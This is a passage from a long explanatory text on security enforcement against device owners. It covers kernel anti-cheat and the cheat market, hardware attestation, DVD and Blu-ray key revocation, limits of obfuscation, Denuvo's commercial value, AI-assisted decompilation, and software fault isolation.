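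Vendors also worry about speed. User-mode software takes longer to reach some system functions, and Anscombe feared that customers who noticed a slowdown would turn protections off. He was also concerned about tampering, because criminals already use tools made to disable EDR products. The first products are only now reaching customers, so little is known yet about how well the platform handles either problem.

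Anscombe expected some functions to run in user mode and others in the kernel, possibly within the same product. The published details support this. Many vendors use kernel drivers to collect network information, and Microsoft does not list network traffic among the areas the first release covers. Even a product that did all its scanning in user mode would probably keep a small driver, because the platform checks for a protected process and, according to Microsoft's documentation, a vendor must have an early-launch driver to run its service as one.

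## Anti-cheat software on the player's own computer

People who install antivirus software usually want it to work, but cheaters in online games want the anti-cheat software to fail, and they own the computer it runs on. According to *Anti-Cheat Technology in Online Gaming*, a set of Rutgers University lecture notes, this fundamentally changes the problem. Malware normally has to get onto a machine by deception, whereas a cheater installs the cheat on purpose and will turn off any protection that interferes with it.

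The two most popular cheats in online shooting games are wallhacks, which show opponents through walls, and aimbots, which aim the player's weapon. Cheating costs publishers money because honest players leave. In a 2018 survey by the security company Irdeto, 77% of online gamers said they would probably stop playing if they believed others were cheating, and 37% admitted to cheating.

### From user mode to the hardware

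Phillip Koskinas runs anti-cheat at Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends and Valorant. In *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, he recalls that almost two decades ago a cheater could change the memory of a running game, and the server would pass the change on to the other players. Publishers responded by adding user-mode checks for altered game files, foreign code inside the game and known cheating tools. They also obfuscated their games to slow down anyone studying them.

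Cheat developers then moved their cheats into the kernel, where a cheat could deceive user-mode checks as a rootkit deceives a scanner. Publishers followed with kernel drivers of their own, which gave both sides the same privilege again. Publishers still had an advantage because Windows normally loads only signed drivers. A publisher can get a signature openly, while a cheat developer usually has to find a weakness in Windows or in another company's signed driver.

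Load order also mattered, as it does for antimalware drivers. A cheat that entered the kernel before the game started could hide from an anti-cheat driver that loaded later. When Riot released Vanguard in 2020, it therefore had the driver start with the computer, and Valorant would not run unless the driver had been running since start-up.

Some cheats now run beneath the kernel, in a hypervisor or in code that loads before Windows. Others use extra hardware. An expansion card can read the computer's memory without involving the processor, a technique called direct memory access, and a computer-vision program on a second computer can analyze the game's video and operate the controls. An anti-cheat driver has no privilege over a hypervisor below it and cannot inspect a second computer.

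Publishers have answered by asking for protections built into the machine. Secure Boot, which virtualization-based security also requires, guards against cheats that start before Windows. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of memory an expansion card can reach. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that holds keys the rest of the computer can't read. It also enables attestation, in which a machine provides signed evidence of which software it is running.

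Windows 11 now uses the TPM to record drivers, as Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode that stops anti-cheat loading at boot* (2026) explains. The TPM holds a value that software can extend but not overwrite. Each time Windows loads a driver, the new value is a hash of the old value combined with the driver's own hash. Suppose drivers A, B and C load in that order, and a cheat that controls the kernel later deletes B from the list of loaded drivers. The cheat can't change the TPM's value to match the edited list, so when the anti-cheat software recalculates the chain from A and C, it gets a different value and rejects the list.

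This lets anti-cheat software check what happened while it wasn't running. The software still has to identify which drivers are dangerous, and the record doesn't help detect cheats that use a camera pointed at the screen.

### What games require in 2026

In June 2026 Riot began letting some players run Vanguard's driver only while they play. Kernel anti-cheat in games such as Call of Duty already worked that way, according to PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off*. To qualify, a computer needs a recent version of Windows 11 with Secure Boot, a TPM, an IOMMU and virtualization-based security, including memory integrity. About a third of Riot's players already met these conditions, and only about 3% had hardware that could not meet them. The rest would need to change their settings, and those who prefer not to can leave the driver running all day.

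League of Legends requires TPM 2.0 on Windows, according to Kicevski's *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0* (2026), and Valorant also requires Secure Boot on Windows 11. Battlefield 6 won't run without Secure Boot, so people who turned it off to install Linux alongside Windows can't play, according to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026).

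Epic Games plans to bring Fortnite to Linux without a kernel driver. Instead, it asks for a kernel signed with a recognised key, TPM 2.0, Secure Boot, a record of the start-up sequence stored in the TPM and, except on handheld devices, an IOMMU (*Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating*, 2026). Epic had kept Fortnite off Linux because its existing anti-cheat software was weaker there than on Windows.

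Microsoft is turning such demands into a standard service. Its *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) describes a single yes-or-no result that covers eight existing protections, with general release planned for 2027. A program can request this result from Windows or obtain a hardware-backed token that the publisher verifies on its own server. The token is more secure because a cheat might interfere with a check on the player's computer but has no access to the publisher's server. Battle.net, the launcher for Blizzard's games, is testing the service, though none of the companies involved has announced that it will lock out machines that fail.

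### Objections to kernel anti-cheat

An anti-cheat driver can observe far more than the game. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024), a paper for the ARES security conference, compared four anti-cheat products with rootkits. It gave a product one point for each of seven traits: evading detection, disguising its code, starting with the operating system or earlier, allowing remote control, sending out information, manipulating network traffic and being hard to remove. It classed any product with four or more points as rootkit-like.

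FACEIT, a platform that runs competitive matches for games such as Counter-Strike, scored 5 for its anti-cheat software. Vanguard scored 4, BattlEye 3 and Easy Anti-Cheat, which Epic owns, 2. All four disguised their code and sent information about the computer to their makers, and none manipulated network traffic. For comparison, the researchers also gave a 5 to Flame, a real rootkit that Kaspersky Lab found in the Middle East in 2012.

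That tie shows that the score is a poor measure of harm, because the traits cover technique but not purpose or consent. Some of them are part of how security software works, since antimalware drivers also start early and Microsoft disguises PatchGuard. The total also depends on details that change. Vanguard would presumably lose a point and drop below the threshold on a computer where it no longer starts with Windows. The comparison is more useful as a warning that an owner can't easily tell from outside what such a driver does and has to rely on the company behind it.

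Anti-cheat drivers also create security risks. A flaw in a driver can crash the whole machine, as CrowdStrike's did, or give an attacker control of the kernel. In 2022 a ransomware developer used the anti-cheat driver from the game Genshin Impact to disable antivirus software, as PC Gamer's *According to experts on kernel level anticheat, two things are abundantly clear* recounts. FACEIT at one point told players to turn off memory integrity so that it could monitor the system better, which made Windows more vulnerable to ordinary malware. Riot now rewards players for turning that feature on.

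Developers reply that kernel access matters less than people think. Paul Chamberlain, a software engineer who has worked on anti-cheat, told an interviewer that any program can do whatever its user can do, including switching on the webcam, and called the argument about the kernel "kind of a distraction". Other developers said that a publisher caught abusing its access would lose its customers' trust. Koskinas argued that how the software works should stay secret because cheat developers are always looking for weaknesses.

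Chamberlain has a good point about privacy, since an ordinary program can already read most of what people want to keep private. The point is weaker for security. An ordinary program cannot stop a protected antivirus service, but a kernel driver can, and attackers have used Genshin Impact's anti-cheat driver to do so. Even a company with good intentions can ship a driver with flaws that attackers can exploit.

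Attestation relieves some of these worries but adds another, because it lets a publisher decide which operating systems people may run on their own machines if they want to play. Someone who builds their own Linux kernel would fail Epic's test unless a recognised organisation signed the kernel. Epic says its ideal is an operating system that prevents tampering with the game and keeps players' data away from both the game company and the anti-cheat software. Epic acknowledges that earlier attempts, including some based on virtualization, have not been widely adopted.

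### The Birmingham study

Whether these drawbacks are justified depends on how much protection the software provides. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the defences of 11 popular shooting games and surveyed the websites that sell cheats for them.

For ethical reasons, the researchers wrote 14 small tests instead of buying cheats and using them in live matches. Most of the tests imitated one building block of a cheat. They ran the tests in each game's menu and during play, and recorded whether the game blocked the attempt, crashed, or banned the account. They also factored the severity of the punishment into their ranking.

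Valorant and Fortnite, which both used kernel drivers, ranked first and second. Counter-Strike 2, Team Fortress 2 and Battlefield 1, which had no kernel drivers, ranked last. But Overwatch 2, which also ran its checks only in user mode, ranked above two games that had kernel drivers. Its publisher banned accounts for lesser offences than other games did and required a new phone number for each new account. Part of the game's strength therefore came from the publisher's control over accounts, which a cheater cannot override from a PC.

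The researchers then looked at 80 sites in Europe and North America. They found professional shops with customer reviews, card payments and subscriptions that ran from a day to three months. A month's access cost between $10 and $240. The sellers publish no accounts, so the researchers estimated each site's revenue by multiplying its monthly visits by the share of visitors who typically buy from an online shop, between 0.7% and 4%, and then by its average price. A site with 100,000 visits a month and an average price of $50 would have 700 to 4,000 customers and take in $35,000 to $200,000 a month. The researchers estimated that the 80 sites together had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and took in $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

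These figures are rough and probably low. Payment records from a court case showed that one seller sold 5,848 cheats for a single game over 19 months, while the researchers' method gave at most 3,699. The estimate also leaves out Asian sites and forum sales. The game-security firm Intorqa put worldwide cheat subscriptions at $3.5 billion a year, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026). That is almost fifty times the top of the Birmingham range. The gap seems too wide for geography alone to explain, and Intorqa has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

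Publishers usually cannot have cheat sellers prosecuted, because selling cheats is not a crime in most countries other than South Korea and China. Civil suits have had mixed results. Blizzard won $8 million from one seller, which then closed. Bungie sued several sellers, and all of them stayed in business, although only one still offered a cheat for Bungie's game Destiny 2.

The researchers found that cheats tended to cost more for games with stronger defences. Across 21 sites, the average price of a game's cheats had a correlation of 0.948 with the strength of its defence, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Price had almost no correlation with a game's popularity. Cheats for well-defended games also worked less of the time. Over 37 days, the sellers' own status pages listed Valorant cheats as available 50% of the time on average, compared with 70% for Fortnite and 98%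 for Battlefield 1. After one update to the game The Finals, half of the cheats the researchers were tracking for it went offline within a day.

Eleven games are a small sample, and three of them used Easy Anti-Cheat, so the cases are not fully independent. The correlation also can't prove that stronger defences caused the higher prices. That is still the obvious explanation, because sellers have to pay for the work of getting past a defence, and the timing of the outages after updates supports it.

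### Why price is a useful measure

The researchers found cheats on sale for every game they studied. Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, concluded in the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* that Windows protects its kernel less well than many people thought. Valorant's and Battlefield 1's defences have both been broken, but cheats for the two games sell at different prices. A cheat's price is a measure, in dollars, of Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor. It reflects repeated work, since the seller must find a new way in whenever the publisher closes the old one.

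Cheating costs more than the subscription price. If a cheat costs $60 a month and works half the time, a month of actual use costs $120. If the cheater also has a one-in-four chance each month of losing a $100 account, that adds an expected $25 per calendar month. A publisher can raise the total by breaking the cheat more often or making bans harder to escape, even if it never stops the cheat permanently.

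The price of a cheat is an imperfect measure of the defence's strength because it also depends on competition between sellers and on what customers will pay. Koskinas reports that AI coding agents have made cheats easier to write, which could lower prices even if no defence became weaker. Thousands of customers also share the cost of one bypass, so each pays far less than it cost to develop. A high price will deter a casual player but perhaps not someone playing for prize money.

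Discouraging most cheaters may be enough for ordinary play, since a game can survive some spoiled matches. Riot says cheaters affect about 0.7% of ranked matches in its PC games, though that figure can include only the cheaters it eventually caught. The price of a bypass would be a much less reassuring measure for a system where a single breach could do irreparable damage.

### What the server can do

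The server belongs to the publisher, not the cheater. In most competitive games the server now keeps the official version of the match, and the player's computer only sends requests. If a weapon holds 30 bullets and a modified game sends a request to fire a 31st without reloading, the server rejects it. A cheater can change the bullet count on their screen, but that doesn't affect the match.

The server can also withhold information. Suppose two players stand on opposite sides of a wall. If the server sends each computer the other player's position, the game draws the wall in front of the opponent, but the publisher still has to protect the position in the memory of a machine that a cheater may control. If the server waits until the opponent is about to come into view, no cheat on that machine can read the position before then, whether the cheat runs in user mode, in the kernel or on an expansion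 card.

Network delay makes this harder in fast games. If data takes a tenth of a second to arrive and the opponent runs at six metres a second, the server has to send the opponent's position while they are still at least 0.6 metres from the corner, or they will appear too late. A wallhack can still exploit that brief warning. Koskinas says that the server can't hide everything in a fast tactical shooter, whereas League of Legends sends players' computers so little extra information that reading the game's memory is of limited use. Silva reported in *Call of Duty* that Activision is adding a form of this protection called server culling to Modern Warfare 4.

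When an opponent steps into the open, the server must send their position so the player can see them, and the player's computer sends back the direction of a shot. A shot aimed by software is a legal move, and the server can't tell it from a skilled player's shot using that one message. It has to infer cheating from behaviour over time, such as reactions that are too fast or too consistent for a human. Collins and colleagues note that many aimbots now imitate natural aiming to avoid this kind of detection, and Riot's behavioural system for Valorant mostly catches the blatant cases.

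Subtler detection leads to false accusations. If 7 matches in 1,000 contain a cheater, a detector that caught all 7 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would also flag about 10 clean matches. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) adds that these detectors often need large sets of labelled examples, and that developers must retrain them as cheats and playing styles change. Smaller studios often can't afford this retraining.

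Once a publisher identifies a cheater, it can ban the account from its servers, whatever software the cheater runs at home. Some publishers also ban the computer. If they identify it by a key built into its TPM, the cheater has to replace the chip or even the whole processor. Many publishers delay their bans because a cheat developer could tell from an immediate ban which action had triggered it. FACEIT typically waits up to a week, while the cheater keeps spoiling matches.

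## Copy protection and licence checks

A game publisher can ban a cheater from its servers, but a ban doesn't affect someone who plays a pirated game offline. Copy protection has to work on the customer's own machine. The vendor gives the customer both the protected work, such as a film or a program, and the code that restricts its use.

Pirates also have an advantage over cheat developers. A cheat has to keep working through the publisher's updates, because the server usually accepts only the current version of the game. A cracked program (a copy with the protection removed) keeps working indefinitely, and once one person has made it, everyone else can download it.

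### A decision inside the customer's program

When a program with a licence check starts, it looks for evidence of payment, such as a serial number or a licence file. If the evidence passes a test, the program continues. Otherwise it shows a message and closes.

Vendors can make a licence very hard to forge. A vendor can sign each licence file with a private key that it keeps secret, and include the matching public key in the program. The public key can verify a signature but can't create one, so a customer could read every instruction in the program and still be unable to write a valid licence. But the instruction that stops the program when the licence is invalid is ordinary code in memory that the customer controls, and a customer who can change that instruction doesn't need to forge a licence.

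A program licensed for only one computer has to find out which computer it is running on, but it gets that information from an operating system that the customer also controls.

Vendors therefore repeat their checks in many places, disguise them and mix them with the rest of the program's code. Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which game publishers have used on PCs since 2014, is a form of digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what customers can do with digital goods they have bought. It gives each copy of a game a ticket that depends partly on the computer's hardware, and it mixes its own code with the game's. These measures raise the work factor but give the checks no privilege over the customer.

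### DVDs and leaked keys

Encryption normally protects a message between two people from a third who lacks the key. When a studio encrypts a film, the buyer is both the recipient and the person the studio distrusts. The buyer's own player must decrypt the film to show it, so it must hold a key or be able to obtain one.

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which the film and electronics industries introduced for DVDs around 1996, gave each licensed manufacturer a player key to build into its machines. Every disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of its disc key, one for each player key. A player decrypted the copy that matched its own key, then used the disc key to unlock the film.

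In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs without a licensed player, after someone had extracted a key from a software player. The industry had no practical way to recover. It couldn't change discs it had already sold. It could have left the copy of the disc key that the leaked key decrypted off future DVDs, but then honest customers whose players used the same key couldn't have watched new films. Even that wouldn't have helped for long, because the cipher was weak and people soon worked out other player keys. CSS keys were 40 bits long, so a computer trying a million keys a second could test all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities in under 13 days.

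CSS's successor, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on Blu-ray discs, was designed on the assumption that keys would leak. Its specification, published in 2005, replaced the secret cipher with a public standard and 128-bit keys, and gave the industry a way to revoke individual players.

A simplified version with eight players shows how revocation works. Arrange the players in a tree: four pairs, two groups of four, and one group of all eight. Every group has its own key, and each player holds the keys of the groups it belongs to, plus one key of its own. Normally a disc carries the film's key encrypted once, under the key that all eight players share. Now suppose somebody extracts the keys from player 3. New discs carry three encrypted copies instead:

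- one for the group of players 5 to 8
- one for the pair of players 1 and 2
- one for player 4 alone

Seven players can still recover the film's key, but the keys from player 3 can't decrypt any of the three encrypted copies of it. With about a million players, the same method needs only 20 copies to exclude one of them. AACS uses a variant that needs fewer copies, especially when many players are revoked.

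Revocation limits the damage from a leak but can't undo it, because discs already pressed still work with the old keys and films already decrypted stay decrypted. After people extracted keys from software players, the consortium that runs AACS revoked those keys in April 2007, and owners of the players had to install updates to watch new discs. By the end of May, somebody had published a key for the new discs. AACS thus replaced a permanent defeat with repeated rounds of leaks and revocations, which was an improvement for the studios because each round protected some new releases for a while.

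### Why some devices get a better picture

Software players caused trouble for both schemes because they keep their keys in a computer's ordinary memory, where the owner can in principle read them. Many phones, televisions and streaming boxes now have a protected area in the processor, separate from the main operating system. The device decrypts the film there and sends the picture to the screen along a protected path, so neither the key nor the decrypted film enters memory that the owner's apps or operating system can read. Unlike a software player, the protected area has privilege over the owner's software.

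Streaming services use this difference to decide which version of a film each device can play. A service can encrypt the standard and high-definition versions under different keys. Before playback, the device sends the service's licence server a hardware-backed attestation of how well it protects keys. The server sends the high-definition key only if the attestation shows strong enough protection. A software player gets the key to a lower-quality version, so anyone who extracts the film from it gets a less valuable copy and can't decrypt the high-definition version.

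This is why the same subscription can produce a sharper picture on a cheap streaming stick than in a browser on an expensive computer. The service's server decides which picture quality to send, and the customer can't edit what runs there. Hardware protection still has limits, because manufacturers make mistakes and anyone can point a camera at a screen.

### What perfect obfuscation would mean

Programs can't rely on encryption in quite the same way as films, because the processor has to execute their instructions. Vendors mostly obfuscate them instead. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues studied whether an ideal form of obfuscation was possible. Their definition of an obfuscator has three parts:

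1. The obfuscated program gives the same output as the original for every input.
2. It isn't drastically larger or slower.
3. Anything that someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code, they could also have worked out efficiently by running the program on inputs of their choice, without seeing any code.

Cryptographers call the third condition the virtual black box property, because reading the code is no more useful than being able to give the program inputs and see its outputs. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

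The proof builds programs that reveal a secret to anyone who has their code. In outline, such a program contains a long random password, a long random reply and a secret, and it has two modes. In the first, it gives the reply if the user enters the password, and otherwise returns zero. In the second, the user enters another program. The original program runs the entered program on the password and reveals the secret if the output matches the reply.

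Someone who has the code, however well disguised, can feed it to the program's own second mode. Obfuscation doesn't change what a program does, so the code gives the right reply and the second mode outputs the secret. Someone who has only the locked box would have to write a program that turns the password into the reply without knowing either, which would take an extremely lucky guess. The code therefore always reveals something that the box does not. The full proof takes more work, partly because a program with a fixed input size can't accept itself as an input.

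These programs are contrived, and nobody sells software like them. The theorem rules out a single method that protects every program perfectly, but it leaves open whether particular useful kinds of program can have ideal protection. Under standard assumptions, some very simple programs can. For example, a program that only checks for one long random password can store a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The theorem also doesn't cover obfuscation that just takes a long time to undo, which is what most vendors buy.

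### The weaker guarantee that cryptographers achieved

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can determine which of them an obfuscated copy came from. For example, one program might calculate (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, padded to equal length. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because the guarantee compares two obfuscated programs with each other rather than with a locked box.

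For years nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator efficiently. Cryptographers published the first candidate in 2013, but it and many of its successors relied on new mathematical assumptions, and researchers broke several of those assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction that is secure if four problems are as hard as researchers believe. Cryptographers had already studied all four for other purposes.

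The result is important in cryptography, where researchers use indistinguishability obfuscation to build many other tools, but it is less useful to software vendors. The 2020 construction is far too slow for commercial programs, and its guarantee is poorly suited to licence checks. A program with a check and the same program without one compute different functions, because they behave differently when the licence is missing. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that turning one into the other is hard.

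Even an ideal obfuscator would only hide how a program works. A customer could still copy the program byte for byte without understanding it, and the copy would work just as well. To stop copying, the vendor has to make the program depend on something the customer can't copy, such as a key inside a chip or a response from a server.

### Denuvo and the value of delay

Many publishers pay for copy protection even though they know pirates will probably crack their games eventually. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) explains that Denuvo charges by subscription, so publishers pay more the longer they keep it in a game. Publishers often remove it quietly after a couple of months of sales.

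William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure what publishers get for the money they spend on Denuvo. His study, published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*, covered 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the largest PC game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Few publishers release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated relative sales from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

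Simply comparing cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because pirates might go after the most popular games first. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted a quick crack and found none. TechSpot reported that price, genre and popularity all seemed irrelevant, as long as cracking groups were interested in the game at all. Volckmann could therefore treat the timing of a crack as roughly random and estimate what a cracked game would have earned if its protection had held.

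Once a crack was available, a game lost about 19% of its revenue in each following week. The loss in total revenue depended heavily on timing. App2Top estimates it at about 20% for a game cracked in its release week, 5% for one cracked after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve. Across all the games, Denuvo protected an average of 15% of total revenue.

These numbers follow from the way games sell. Suppose a game would earn $40 million without piracy, with $8 million in the first week and a fifth less in each week after that. If a crack removes 19% of all later revenue, the publisher's loss depends on how much revenue is still to come:

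| When the crack appears | Revenue still to come | Loss to piracy |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | $40.0 million | $7.6 million |
| After 2 weeks | $25.6 million | $4.9 million |
| After 6 weeks | $10.5 million | $2.0 million |
| After 12 weeks | $2.7 million | $0.5 million |

In this invented example, protection that holds for six weeks saves the publisher $5.6 million compared with a crack at launch. Another six weeks save only about $1.5 million more. After that, a perfect defence could save at most half a million dollars, and the subscription fees for the protection might well exceed that. The example assumes that a crack at launch, six weeks or twelve weeks loses the publisher 19%, 5% or 1% of revenue respectively, which is close to Volckmann's estimates.

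Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* notes that he also considered its technical side effects a drawback. Players have long complained that Denuvo slows games down, though they and the industry disagree about how much. Any slowdown affects paying customers but not people who download a version without Denuvo.

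The study uses reviews and player counts as rough substitutes for sales, and every game in its sample had Denuvo, so the results may not apply to publishers who chose to do without it. They also can't show how many people refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo. But the pattern is plausible and fits how publishers spend their money. Irdeto, which makes Denuvo, also sells it as protection for the weeks after launch.

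The figures also come from a period when games protected by Denuvo usually went uncracked for at least twelve weeks. In 2026 someone using the name voices38 began releasing cracks for a series of protected games, including recent ones. Denuvo sued that September over 26 games, among them Resident Evil Requiem and Black Myth: Wukong. Because it doesn't own the games, it sued under the part of US copyright law that bans circumventing protection measures. According to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), the company asked for damages and an order that would also cover future games, but had been unable to identify the defendant. Voices38, who had by then cracked several more games, replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal".

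Delaying an attacker is useful only when the thing protected loses value quickly. A game makes much of its money in its first few weeks, so copy protection that is broken after three months can still be a commercial success. A company that hopes to exploit a secret formula for twenty years gains very little from the same delay.

### Keeping the valuable part on the server

Online activation moves part of the licence check to the vendor. The program sends the customer's serial number and a description of the computer to the vendor's server. The server checks how many computers already use that number and, if the total is within the limit, returns a signed approval. The vendor can detect a serial number shared by thousands of people and refuse new activations. The customer can't alter the server's records, but the program that acts on the approval still runs on the customer's computer.

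Some vendors require a constant internet connection. Ubisoft, whose chief executive once put the piracy rate for its PC games above 90%, called its online-only protection a success, though it was judging its own policy. Its customers had to accept that a game they had bought would stop if they went offline.

Copy protection becomes much stronger when the vendor's server does work that the customer needs. A desktop program for planning delivery routes, for example, gives the customer the road data and the route-finding code along with a licence check. In a hosted version, the customer's browser sends a list of addresses, and the vendor's server checks the account, calculates the route and sends it back. Removing a check from the browser's code achieves nothing, because the road data and the route-finding code stay on the server. The server can check every request, and the customer cannot tamper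 with it, so it can meet two of Anderson's requirements that a local licence check fails.

Office programs, design tools and many other products now run at least partly on the vendor's servers, an arrangement called software as a service. Companies that sell access to a language model over the internet also keep the model on their own servers, while other companies publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). Vendors have reasons to host software besides copy protection, including steady subscription income and easier updates, but they have to pay for the servers. Customers have to trust the vendor with their data, and they lose the product if the vendor shuts it down. Many products described as online services still install most of their code on the customer's computer, where it is as exposed as before.

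### AI and the cost of understanding a program

Vendors usually ship software as machine code, which a compiler produces from source code. Decompilation reconstructs readable source code from the finished program. This used to take so much skilled labour that the difficulty helped protect even programs whose makers had done nothing to disguise them.

AI greatly reduced that labour in 2026. The website decomp.dev tracked volunteers' progress in decompiling old video games, which used to take several people years for a game of moderate size. On 15 October its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter's view that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can greatly speed up decompilation when people guide and review their work. The site closed its public index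 and stopped taking new entries but kept the pages of existing projects (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*).

Many of these projects aim for source code that compiles into a file byte-for-byte identical to the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this goal suits AI agents because a computer can compare the two files automatically, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person to grade the results. One developer used AI agents to rebuild the source code of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. By October, 83% of its functions matched the original exactly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

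AI was only partly responsible. In some of the best-known projects, AI agents mostly finished work that volunteers had been doing for five or six years, and people had also built better tools. Most of the games were old, and their makers had not obfuscated the code as heavily as Denuvo does. The evidence is therefore strong for ordinary programs and weaker for obfuscated ones. Vendors would still be unwise to assume that obfuscation will protect a program for as long as it used to, since its purpose is to make the program hard to understand.

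Publishers would lose more money if cracks came sooner, even if every protection already failed eventually. In the example above, a crack after two weeks instead of twelve raises the publisher's loss from $0.5 million to $4.9 million. Vendors can use AI to change their obfuscation more often, but already cracked copies will keep working.

Easier decompilation does much less damage to protection that depends on a secret the customer never receives. Reading a program's source code doesn't reveal the private key that signs its licences or a calculation that runs only on the vendor's server.

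But a competitor may not need the original code. Koebler describes a wave of mostly functional AI-written imitations of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office, as well as "clean room" copies of small developers' games, made without looking at the original code. Anyone who can use a product and see how it responds can ask an AI system to write another that behaves the same way. Neither a server nor an ideal obfuscator prevents this, because the customer can still choose inputs and see outputs. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that software engineers keep saying the software-as-a-service business model is dying. That may be premature, since a hosted product can also depend on data, computing power or a network of users that an imitator lacks, but a vendor whose only advantage was that its code was hard to write has much less left to protect.

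## Where enforcement works without hardware privilege because code is checked first

Software fault isolation constrains code without having more privilege than that code. It lets a program run untrusted code inside its own memory, where the processor treats the two alike, and still stops that code from damaging anything outside its assigned area. PatchGuard, anti-cheat drivers and licence checks also run at the same privilege level as their opponents, but opponents have got past all of them.

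### Forcing an address into range

The usual way to contain untrusted code is to run it as a separate process, whose memory the hardware keeps apart, but every call between the two processes then goes through the kernel. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) found that sending one byte to another process and back took about 205 microseconds on a workstation of the day, compared with a tenth of a microsecond for an ordinary call within a program. That is too slow for a database that calls an outsider's function thousands of times per query.

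They instead put the untrusted module in the same process as its host and rewrote the module's machine code. Suppose addresses are five-digit numbers and the module owns those from 70,000 to 79,999. Before each write whose destination isn't known in advance, the compiler inserts code that replaces the first digit of the address with 7. A write to 71,234 is unaffected. A write to 31,234, which belongs to the host, goes to 71,234 instead, so the module corrupts its own data rather than the host's. Real addresses are binary, and the replacement takes two instructions, one to clear the leading bits and one to set them to the module's pattern.

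A hostile module might jump straight to the write and skip the inserted code. To guard against this, the write takes its address from a register that only the inserted code may change, so the register holds an address beginning with 7 whatever route the module takes.

The module's author could also leave out the inserted instructions. The host therefore runs a verifier, which reads the machine code before the module starts and rejects the module if any unsafe write or jump lacks the required instructions, so the host doesn't have to trust the author or the compiler. The module can write only to its data area, which is separate from its code, so it can't change the code once the verifier has approved it.

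The extra instructions slowed programs by 4.3% on average. This version protects the host's data from changes but doesn't keep it secret, because it doesn't confine reads. Confining reads as well raised the slowdown to between 18% and 22%, depending on the machine. In a test with the POSTGRES database, isolation added 2% to 6% to the running time of four queries. Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have added 19% to 39%.

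### Control over what runs

This arrangement works because the module cannot act before the host has checked it and cannot alter the check afterwards. Enforcement holds wherever both conditions are met, provided the check is correct.

Hardware privilege can enforce limits on code, as when a kernel restrains applications, but so can control over which code gets to run. A verified module has less privilege than its host in the broad sense, because it can't change the limits on what it may do. But the verifier sets those limits, whereas the processor would let the module write anywhere in the process.

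A licence check meets neither condition, since the customer can start the program without asking the vendor and can edit the check. Giving the vendor a verifier wouldn't help, because the customer could skip that too. Software fault isolation protects whoever controls a machine from the code they load, so it doesn't help the makers of anti-cheat software and copy protection, who need to protect their code from that person.

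Checking code first also limits which programs can run. No verifier can determine for every program whether it will stay inside its memory, because the problem is undecidable in general. So verifiers accept only programs in a restricted style that is easy to check and reject the rest, including many harmless ones.

### Native Client and the search for a correct verifier

Google used the idea to let websites supply compiled programs to its Chrome browser. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, so the same bytes can mean something different if execution begins in the middle of an instruction. To handle this, *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) requires that no instruction cross a 32-byte boundary and that every computed jump land on one. The verifier, written in fewer than 600 C statements, can then list every instruction that could ever run and reject a module that contains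 a forbidden one, such as a direct call to the operating system.

The original version of Native Client relied partly on hardware. Older x86 processors have segment registers that limit which memory a program can reach, but an ordinary program can reload them. Native Client's verifier rejects any module containing an instruction that would do so, so the module cannot change the limit. The average slowdown on a standard set of benchmarks was under 5%, though a few programs slowed by 11% to 13%. *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, by Sehr, Muth and colleagues, describes a later version that confines writes in software alone, with an average slowdown of under 5% on ARM processors and 7% on 64-bit x86.

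A fault in the verifier defeats the whole scheme, and verifiers have had faults. A contest Google held to find weaknesses in Native Client turned up bugs in early versions that attackers could have exploited. *RockSalt* (2012), by Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, presented a smaller replacement for Native Client's verifier and proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq. The proof relies on a model of the x86 processor, which they had to build themselves and test against real chips.

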